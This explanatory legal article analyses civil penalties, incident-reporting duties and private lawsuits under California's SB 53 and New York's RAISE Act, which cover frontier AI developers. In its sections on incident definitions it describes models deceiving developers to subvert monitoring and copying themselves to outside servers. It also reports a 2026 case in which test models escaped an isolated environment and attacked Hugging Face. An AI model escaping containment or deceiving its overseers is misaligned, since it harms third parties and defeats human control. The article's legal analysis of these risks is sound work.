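# Civil penalties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

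## What do the two laws require, and of whom?

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) require companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they guard against catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. A large company that fails to do so risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

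The two laws came within three months of each other. The California dates below come from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The New York dates come from a summary by the law firm Wiley on Mondaq (2026) and from Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047.
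- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs a chapter amendment to RAISE, a follow-up law with the changes that she and the legislature had agreed on.
- 10 November 2026: New York opens the portal where large developers must register.
- 1 January 2027: RAISE takes effect.

The March amendment repealed RAISE's original article and replaced it with a new one, so 2025 descriptions of the law often cover rules that no longer exist. The new text follows California's closely, in many places word for word. Hochul's signing statement, in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, presented RAISE as building on California's framework and creating a "unified benchmark".

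### Which companies the laws cover

Coverage turns on two numbers: 10^26 operations and $500 million.

Both statutes define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer chip performs. A hundred thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would reach that total in under twelve days. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer, so some duties can apply before a product exists.

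A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a laboratory inside a big corporation can meet the threshold even if its own revenue is small. Because the test uses the preceding year's revenue, a fast-growing start-up that passes $500 million in March may still have only the lighter set of duties until the following January.

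Neither statute names a company. CalMatters (2025) gave Google and OpenAI as examples of firms under SB 53, and Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* added Anthropic and Meta. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* listed those four and xAI under the 2025 version of RAISE. In November 2026, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* named OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms that must register in New York. These five are the plausible members of the top class, but the lists are outsiders' judgments. Developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used to train a model, so outsiders can check the revenue test far more easily than the computing test.

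SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The factors it must consider include whether people outside a company could verify that the law covers it. New York's law goes further by requiring its regulator to publish a list of the large developers that have registered.

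Companies that only buy or use AI tools fall outside both laws. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is a harder case. The statutes count the original training run together with any modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which could be read as attributing the entire original run to the second company. A National Law Review (2026) compliance guide to RAISE says only that fine-tuning and material modification need closer assessment.

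RAISE covers only frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. A chatbot that New Yorkers can use presumably meets that test. The law exempts Empire AI, the state's research consortium, and accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI.

### What developers must do

Nearly every duty in the two laws depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. Both statutes define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack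 or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws therefore don't cover biased hiring tools, defamation or copyright infringement, however much harm they do. They also don't cover a fall in a company's share price, since neither law counts lost equity value as property damage.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
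|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Same |
| Publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk assessments | No later than release | Same |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
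| Alert police or another suitable authority to imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use of models | Large developers | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; for large ones, also about their framework | Continuous | Continuous |
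| Register and share the regulator's costs | Large developers | No such duty | From 1 January 2027; renew every two years |

Both laws centre on the framework, in which a large developer must address ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour) and how it responds to incidents. Neither legislature wrote a safety standard, so the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, which the law then obliges it to follow. Several developers already published such documents voluntarily, as both legislatures acknowledged in their findings, but breaking one's own framework is now a violation. This gives developers a reason to promise little. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, because a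 developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. It is uncertain whether a court would see much difference.

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report needs only a website address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card, the technical document that companies often issue alongside a model, satisfies the duty if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

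The duty to publish a report begins with deployment, which both laws define as making a model available to a third party. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own engineers therefore does not have to publish a report on it. To cover that gap, developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, which the public cannot obtain through freedom-of-information requests. California lets a developer set another reasonable schedule for these summaries by notifying the state in writing. New York's regulator must agree to any other schedule, and National Law Review reports that the regulator's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter.

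The list of reportable incidents is shorter than the phrase "critical safety incident" suggests. It has four entries:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

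Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. If someone stole a copy of a company's most valuable model but injured no one, the theft alone would not trigger a report in either state.

The gap between the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines is also larger than it looks, because they start at different moments. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer in New York therefore cannot safely wait for its internal investigation to finish. The 24-hour alert goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, and in New York, as Infobae notes, it does not replace the 72-hour report.

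The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest, reasonable forecast about a model's safety should therefore not count as a violation if it proves wrong.

Only New York requires registration. A large developer must file a disclosure statement listing its business names, addresses and three contact people. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The state divides the cost of running the programme among the registered companies.

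SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who handle critical-safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give employees in these roles an internal channel for anonymous reports. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

### Who receives the reports

In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services (OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries and the public can also report incidents. OES must review what developers send and, from 1 January 2027, produce an annual report with anonymized totals. It can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. It cannot fine anyone. Its rule-making power under the act is also narrow.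 It may designate a federal reporting regime that is at least substantially equivalent as an alternative way to comply.

New York assigned the RAISE Act to its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services (DFS). The statute, as published by the New York State Senate, refers only to "an office" within the department. The state has since named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, became deputy director for the RAISE Act only in September 2026, when DFS staff were already working on the law.

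DIGIT has wider authority than OES. It can write regulations to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. It can also impose one sanction without going to court: after notice and a hearing, it may charge a developer $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing or false information in one goes uncorrected. For the million-dollar penalties, it has to rely on the attorney general, to whom it may forward reports. Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for this work on 17 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

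### What a civil penalty is

A civil penalty is money that a person or company pays the government for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a guilty verdict can bring prison or a criminal fine. In a civil case, the state usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE makes it a crime to break its safety duties.

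Unlike civil penalties, damages go to the person who suffered the harm, and a court sets them by the size of the loss. A civil penalty requires no victim, so a large developer could owe one for a missing document that hurt nobody. A court may consider severity when it sets the penalty, but the maximum for a single violation stays the same even if the incident behind it killed fifty people.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys can be held in contempt of court. For a very rich company, an injunction could matter more than a fine, since it might force the company to publish a missing framework or delay a release. The penalty provisions of the two laws provide only for monetary penalties, though SB 53 separately provides for injunctions for whistleblowers who face retaliation. Both acts leave rights and remedies under other laws intact,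 so an attorney general might seek an injunction under those laws.

RAISE expressly creates no private right of action, which is a person's legal power to sue over a breach of a statute without waiting for the government to act. SB 53 has much the same effect for its penalties, because only the attorney general can sue to collect them. Someone injured by a frontier model could still bring an ordinary claim, such as negligence, against its developer, but could not collect the penalty for an unfiled incident report.

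## Which failures can be fined, and for how much?

California and New York can seek a million-dollar penalty for any of four failures: an unfiled incident report, a missing or deficient document, a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a breach of the company's own frontier AI framework. The lists in section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2025) and section 1427 of the New York General Business Law (*Violations*, 2026) match almost word for word.

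For any alleged failure, the state must prove that the defendant was a large frontier developer at the time, meaning that it met both the computing and the revenue thresholds. In New York, a company that has registered with DIGIT as a large developer will find this hard to deny. New York must also show that the model was developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

Neither penalty clause contains a word like "knowingly" or "intentionally", so on their face, both make a company liable for forgetting a document as well as for withholding one. Neither law gives developers a grace period to correct a violation, though an attorney general can decline to sue a company that fixes a mistake quickly.

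### Missing and deficient documents

A large developer is liable if it "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" that the law requires. Because the document must be "compliant," the state can sue over one that exists but is incomplete. The rule covers the framework, any materially modified framework and the justification for the change, the transparency report for each model, and the confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

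Some of these cases would be easy to prove. If a company released a new model on Monday and published its transparency report on Thursday, the dates alone would be enough. A report that didn't say how far outside evaluators were involved would also be a clear violation, because that information is required.

Other cases would depend on words that both legislatures left undefined. A company must produce a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, and developers update their models often. Each developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. The state would probably have to apply the company's own test or argue that the test is so lax that the framework is deficient.

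The meaning of "deploy" could also be disputed. Under both laws, a company does not deploy a model by giving it to a third party primarily for development or evaluation, so it can send an unreleased model to outside testers without publishing anything. A company that opened a "beta test" to a million people would presumably face a dispute over whether its primary purpose was development or evaluation.

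Improper redactions can also make a document deficient. Both laws allow redactions only for limited purposes, such as protecting trade secrets. If a developer redacted a test result because it was embarrassing, the state could argue that the published report was not compliant. The unredacted copy, which the developer must keep, would be the best evidence.

New York may require more documents in the future. New York General Business Law section 1429 (2026) lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements, including that frameworks be sent to the office. Section 1427 covers documents required "under this article", and a court could well hold that this includes documents DIGIT requires by regulation.

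### False and misleading statements

For this violation, the state must prove that the company made a statement that was false or misleading in a material way about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, its management of that risk, or its implementation of or compliance with its framework. The law covers only those subjects, so a false claim about a model's mathematical ability would not count.

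The ban also covers statements outside the documents that the law requires, so a blog post, an interview or testimony to a legislative committee could violate it. New York's rule used to be narrower. According to National Law Review, the version of RAISE that Hochul signed in December 2025 barred developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the act. The current text, in New York General Business Law's *Transparency requirements* (2026), omits both the word "knowingly" and the limit to those documents, but it has the same exception as California's law for reasonable statements made in good faith.

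That exception applies only if the speaker honestly believed the statement (good faith) and a sensible company with the same information would have said the same thing (reasonableness). Suppose an executive sincerely says that a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, but has not read the company's own test results, which suggest that it can. The statement was made in good faith but was probably not reasonable, so the exception would probably not apply. It would also not apply if the executive knew of an unpublished test that clearly contradicted the claim, even if all the public evidence supported it.

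Neither statute assigns the burden of proving the exception. Courts often place that burden on the party claiming the exception, which here would be the company. An attorney general would still want the internal emails and test results before filing suit, because without them it may be hard to show that the statement was false.

### Unreported incidents

To fine a developer for failing to report an incident, the state must prove that a critical safety incident happened, that it involved one of the developer's frontier models, that the developer knew enough to start the deadline, and that no proper report arrived in time. A late report should count as a failure, because the deadline is part of the duty.

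California's deadline runs from discovery, so a company that learned of an event in March could argue that the deadline runs from May, when it discovered that the event met the legal definition. The reasonable-belief test in New York General Business Law section 1422 leaves less room for this argument.

The 24-hour duty to alert the authorities to imminent danger is in the same section as the reporting duty, so failing to give the alert can probably be fined too. But the statutes use "disclose" for the alert and "report" for the filing, so a defendant might argue that the fine for failing to report doesn't cover the alert.

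Many disputes would never reach the question of deadlines, because the company would argue that the event was not a critical safety incident. AGORA's copy of SB 53 and New York General Business Law's *Definitions* (2026) give that term the same meaning in substance. Each of the definition's four entries contains a condition that excludes events most people would call serious.

| Type of incident | Limiting condition | Example that falls outside |
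|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them | Death or bodily injury results | Criminals use stolen weights to commit fraud, and the victims lose only money |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and must have materialized | A model acting without human oversight destroys $400 million worth of data |
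| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | A model copies itself to outside servers and keeps running, but hurts nobody |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A model deceives a customer, or gets past a control without deceiving anyone |

The $400 million example depends on what it means for a catastrophic risk to "materialize". The word most naturally means that the catastrophe has happened, which would require more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. An attorney general could argue that some harm from an event that might have killed hundreds is enough. That reading would make many more incidents reportable, but it fits the wording less well.

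The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than this general type of AI model. It excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. Both laws count intangible property, however, so a cyberattack could reach the $1 billion mark by destroying data alone.

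In July 2026, during SB 53's first year in force, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That conclusion is understandable, because without an injury, a death or a billion-dollar loss, only the definition's entry on deception could have applied, and it requires the model to have deceived its own developer. The definition does not list breaking into somebody else's system. The attack would not have been exempt merely because it happened during testing, since the exemption covers only tests designed to elicit the deception.

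OpenAI then asked for a wider law, proposing that developers monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. The claims reported in CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* were public nuisance and a breach of the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general statute against unlawful business practices. The same month, *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, listed the reporting of sufficient information on serious incidents among the things California still needs to ensure.

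Both legislatures had broader wording available. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of critical safety incident, which includes the theft of model weights if it results in injury or property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it doesn't affect what a company must report. In New York, National Law Review's summary of the December 2025 version lists as incidents the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model. An earlier bill text from the New York State Senate covered incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so nobody had to be hurt first. The Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to qualify under that language.

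A developer that opts to report under a designated federal regime instead, but fails to meet the federal requirements, would violate the state law. This rule is in the same section as the ordinary reporting duty, so the million-dollar penalty should apply to those violations too.

### Breaches of the company's own framework

To prove this violation, the state must show what the framework promised and that the company did something else. If a framework commits the company to an outside assessment before every major release, and the company ships a model without one, the state has a case. It doesn't have to show that the assessment would have found a problem.

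There is no good-faith exception for this failure, and the provision does not use the word "materially". Even a trivial departure is therefore technically a violation, though it would presumably bring a small penalty or none. The state is likely to have more difficulty with vague commitments, because a company cannot easily break a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

The state must also identify which version of the framework was in force. A developer may change its framework at any time and has 30 days to publish a material modification with a justification. A company accused of skipping a safeguard on 1 June could say that it had dropped the safeguard on 31 May and still had time to publish the change. Neither statute requires a change to be published before it takes effect. A court might still be unsympathetic if the company had no written record of the change until the attorney general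 contacted it.

Much, but not all, of the evidence would be inside the company. In each transparency report, large developers must summarize the steps they took to fulfil their framework for the model being reported on. Outsiders can compare that summary with the commitments in the framework. A company that claims to have taken a step it skipped may have committed two violations, by breaking its framework and by making a false statement about it.

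Section 1427 of New York's law, which has no counterpart in California's, preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. That argument would help little against a charge of failing to publish or report, because none of the four violations requires the state to prove that the company caused harm. It could matter when a court considers severity, or in an ordinary injury lawsuit.

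### Duties that carry no fine

Both penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold but had $500 million or less in revenue the previous year must still meet the requirements for all frontier developers. But neither state can collect a penalty from it under these clauses, even if it ignores every requirement.

A developer with $400 million in revenue could release a frontier model with no report, lie about the model's ability to help with biological weapons and conceal a fatal incident. It would have broken both laws several times, but its maximum fine under sections 22757.15 and 1427 would be zero because those sections penalize only large frontier developers. Growing past $500 million in revenue the following year would not obviously change that, since the company was not a large frontier developer when it broke the rules.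 Other statutes might cover some of this conduct.

California's legislature chose to be lenient with small companies. In SB 53's findings, it cited "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and acknowledged that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, when more legislation may be needed. But the computing threshold already excludes companies far behind the frontier. The developers in this gap have trained a model large enough for the law to cover but haven't earned much money yet. Oddly, in California, an employee of such a company who handles critical-safety risks has legal protection for reporting a violation that SB 53 does not punish with a fine.

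The four failures also leave out some duties of large developers. They do not cover destroying the unredacted copy of a report before five years have passed. A large developer must also review its framework at least once a year, but if it skips the review, no document is missing unless the framework needed an update. California's Labor Code provides separate remedies for retaliation against whistleblowers, including attorney's fees for an employee who wins.

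### Caps, severity and counting

California's law allows penalties of up to $1 million, and New York's allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law sets a minimum, so a court could order a company to pay $5,000 for a report that was one day late.

Both laws tie the amount of the fine only to the severity of the violation, without mentioning the number of people affected or the company's intent, past conduct or wealth. A judge could fairly easily treat the first three as aspects of severity. Wealth is harder to include, because a missing report is no more severe when a richer company fails to publish it. The maximum fine is also the same for a developer with $600 million in revenue as for one with $60 billion.

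Because penalties apply per violation, the total depends heavily on how violations are counted, which neither law explains. Some cases are easy. A company that misses four quarterly summaries has failed to send four documents, and a company that hides two separate incidents has failed to make two reports. But if a framework requires five safety tests before release and the company skips them all, it may have committed one violation or five. A misleading sentence that appears in a blog post, a system card and a speech could also count as one violation or three.

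The maximum fine depends most on whether each day of a continuing failure counts as a new violation. If a transparency report is missing for 90 days and that counts as one violation, California's ceiling is $1 million. If each day is a new violation, California's ceiling is $90 million and New York's is $268 million ($1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 89).

The case against daily counting is strong, at least in New York. The same article of the General Business Law sets a penalty "for each day" that a company fails to register, but section 1427 has no such words. A court would probably infer that the legislature meant the million-dollar penalties to apply once per failure. California's act has no daily penalty to support the same inference, but it doesn't mention daily violations either. An attorney general there could cite the act's instruction that courts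 construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, but that is a weak basis for multiplying a fine by 90. New York's amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), has no such instruction.

New York's increase from $1 million to $3 million applies to a "subsequent" violation, a term the law does not define. In ordinary English it means later, so a second violation in June would be subsequent to one in March even if the attorney general sued over both in a single case. A defendant would argue that higher penalties for repeat offenders exist to punish those who ignored a warning, and that a company has had no warning until a court has ruled against it. Courts often read penalty provisions narrowly when the wording is unclear, which would help the defendant. But the legislature could easily have written "after a judgment" and did not, which supports the ordinary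 reading.

The $3 million maximum would rarely apply under the defendant's reading. The state would first have to win a case, or perhaps secure a settlement that admits a violation, and only later conduct could carry the higher maximum. The state's reading would apply that maximum to every violation after the first. The text also leaves open whether a first violation ever expires, so a company with one late report in 2027 might still face the higher maximum in 2037. The later violation does not have to be of the same kind, so the first could be a missing document and the second a misleading statement.

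DIGIT might resolve some of this by regulation. If it defined "violation" or "subsequent," companies would at least know how the state intends to count violations. If the attorney general sued, a court would still decide how much weight to give the definition.

### New York's daily penalty for registration failures

DIGIT can itself impose a much smaller penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement. Under New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the programme's costs.

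The daily amount does not vary with severity and the total has no limit, so a full year without registration would cost $365,000. DIGIT may also charge an amount equal to any unpaid share of the costs. Both charges require notice and a hearing first.

A company that registers properly could still fall into violation later. It must renew its disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially. In a privately held company, a funding round that takes a new investor past the 5 percent disclosure threshold could well require an early renewal. If the company forgot to renew, its statement would no longer be current, and DIGIT could start counting days toward a penalty.

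The duty to register falls on a "large frontier developer", but the penalty applies to any person who operates a "large frontier model", a term the article does not define. The text is also unclear on whether the days before DIGIT gives notice count towards the total. When the registration portal opened in November 2026, a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work, according to The Paypers.

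An unfiled disclosure statement might also bring a million-dollar penalty. The daily penalty applies "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the article, and a disclosure statement looks like a document that the article requires a company to transmit. The attorney general could therefore sue over the same omission under section 1427. A company would respond that the legislature used the word "filed" for these statements and set a separate penalty for them.

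### A worked example

Suppose that a large developer releases a new model on 1 March 2027 without a transparency report or the outside assessment that its framework required before release. In June, the model causes a critical safety incident, and the company does not report it. Assume that each failure counts as one violation of maximum severity.

California's maximum is $3 million, at $1 million for each failure. New York's depends on what "subsequent" means.

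| Reading of New York's law | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Every violation after the first is subsequent | $1m + $3m + $3m | $7 million |
| The two failures on release day both count as first violations, and the June failure is subsequent | $1m + $1m + $3m | $5 million |
| None is subsequent, because no court had already ruled against the company | $1m + $1m + $1m | $3 million |

If the company also operated in New York for 90 days without registering, DIGIT could add $90,000, bringing the total to between $3.09 million and $7.09 million. If the attorney general persuaded a court that the failure to register was also a subsequent violation of section 1427, the maximum would rise to $10.09 million.

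The two states could pursue the same conduct separately. One report missing from one website breaks both laws, and each act leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place. Without the registration failure, the combined maximum for the three violations would be between $6 million and $10 million.

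## Who can sue, and who cannot?

Only the attorneys general of California and New York can sue for the million-dollar penalties. Other people can still sue a developer over much of the same conduct, but only under other laws and for other remedies.

| Who | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | SB 53 penalties; injunctions and smaller penalties under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | RAISE penalties; injunctions under Executive Law section 63(12) |
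| Agency that receives the reports | No power to fine | $1,000 a day, for registration failures only |
| Local prosecutors | UCL and false-advertising suits | No role under RAISE |
| Employee punished for reporting a danger | Suit under SB 53's whistleblower chapter | Suit under the general Labor Law |
| Customer who lost money | UCL suit for an injunction and a refund | Section 349 suit for damages, if the company deceived customers |
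| Person injured by a model | Ordinary injury suit | Ordinary injury suit |

### Why the two clauses differ

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". This clause applies only to the penalty, not to other remedies. New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) bars courts from reading the RAISE Act to "establish, authorize or create a private right of action", so private plaintiffs cannot base a right to sue on the Act itself, whatever remedy they want.

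If a developer never publishes a required transparency report, a subscriber might ask a judge to order publication. California's clause does not cover her suit because she isn't seeking a penalty, but she would probably still lose. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that private people can sue under a statute only if the legislature clearly intended it, and SB 53 shows that intent only in its whistleblower chapter. In New York, section 1427 would bar her suit. Without that section, a judge would have had to apply the test in *Sheehy v. Big Flats Community Day* (1989) and decide whether the legislature meant to protect people like her and whether private suits would fit its scheme.

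The difference in wording matters more if the subscriber sues under another law and cites the missing report as the company's wrongdoing. California's clause does not address such a suit, but New York's covers any private right of action "associated with violations of this article", which gives a judge more reason to reject the suit.

The word "only" in SB 53 also bars local prosecutors from suing, which California law does not always do. The state's AI Transparency Act, a law in the same code on labelling AI-generated content, lets a city attorney or county counsel sue for $5,000 per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*. That section also makes each day a separate violation. SB 53 has no such rule, which weakens any argument for multiplying its million-dollar penalty by the number of days.

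### Employees who report dangers

SB 53 gives one group of private people, certain whistleblowers, the right to sue. If a company fires a safety researcher after she tells the attorney general that it skipped a test its framework required, she can sue for retaliation under Labor Code section 1107.1. She must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

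If a whistleblower wins, the court can make the company pay her attorney's fees. She can also ask for an injunction early in the case, which the judge must grant if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether her dismissal will discourage colleagues from speaking up, and the injunction stays in force during an appeal. The section doesn't mention damages, but it leaves other remedies in place, and Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) interprets it as allowing damages.

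SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who found an incriminating email would not qualify. It applies only to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or to the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' own incident reports. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects more employees and covers reports to any government agency, and SB 53 leaves it intact.

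Under SB 53, a whistleblower cannot collect any of the million-dollar penalty or force the attorney general to seek it. Under the federal False Claims Act, by contrast, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue in the government's name and keep part of the money recovered.

None of the ten sections of the amended RAISE Act, as listed in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), deals with employees. A New York employee would have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which bars retaliation against workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 is in some respects better than SB 53, because it covers all private-sector employees, former employees and some independent contractors, whatever their jobs. But unlike SB 53, it doesn't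 require large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### How California's Unfair Competition Law could reach SB 53 breaches

The UCL, in section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the ban covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can sue under the UCL when a company breaks almost any other law in the course of business.

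The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can bring these suits without showing that anyone lost anything. They can seek injunctions, restitution (the return of money to people who lost it) and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice and can obtain only an injunction and restitution.

In two 2013 decisions, the California Supreme Court explained how far borrowing can go. In *Rose v. Bank of America*, customers accused a bank of failing to give notices required by the federal Truth in Savings Act. Congress had repealed customers' right to sue under that act, but the court allowed their UCL claim. It reasoned that they were bringing a separate state claim with its own, more limited remedies, not enforcing the federal act.

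In *Zhang v. Superior Court*, a property owner accused her insurer of mishandling a fire claim. The California Supreme Court had ruled in 1988 that private people could not sue under the state's Unfair Insurance Practices Act. It let Zhang sue under the UCL because she also alleged false advertising and bad faith, which are wrongs independent of that act. But it confirmed that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to get around an absolute bar on private suits, so she could not have relied on the insurance act alone.

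SB 53 probably does not bar private plaintiffs from using violations of the act as the basis for a suit under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The provision that only the Attorney General may sue applies to the civil penalty "described in this section", and private UCL plaintiffs cannot collect penalties. The act also states that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the UCL was already in force when SB 53 passed. When the legislature wanted to block such suits in the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, it provided that nothing in that act may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no equivalent sentence.

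A developer would reply that the legislature chose a single enforcer and that private suits would defeat that choice, much as they would have under the insurance act. But the 1988 decision rested on the insurance act's history and scheme, and in *Rose* the court allowed borrowing even after Congress had deliberately removed the private right to sue.

Most private plaintiffs will find it harder to show that they lost money or property. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that shoppers who bought locks because of false "Made in U.S.A." labels had lost money, since they would not otherwise have bought them. Someone who paid for a chatbot subscription because the developer lied about its safeguards could make the same argument. But a customer would probably struggle to show that they lost money because a developer failed to file an incident report.

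Public prosecutors don't face that obstacle. The San Francisco district attorney could presumably bring a UCL suit over a missing transparency report, but she could not seek the million-dollar penalty. If the developer had made a misleading public claim, she could add a claim under the false-advertising statute, which carries its own penalty of up to $2,500 per violation (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*). SB 53 blocks new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it does not mention local prosecutors who enforce state law.

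Even the attorney general has reason to use the UCL, because SB 53 doesn't let him ask for an injunction. His November 2026 UCL suit against OpenAI seeks injunctions as well as penalties, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

### The lawsuit to freeze AI development

Four days before that suit, on 12 November, four nonprofits brought a much more ambitious UCL case in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI division. They want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The order would also stop work on AI that improves itself without human oversight (Legal Reader,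 *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*). An SB 53 penalty could not do either. Only the attorney general can seek that penalty, but this does not block the groups' suit because they are asking for an injunction instead.

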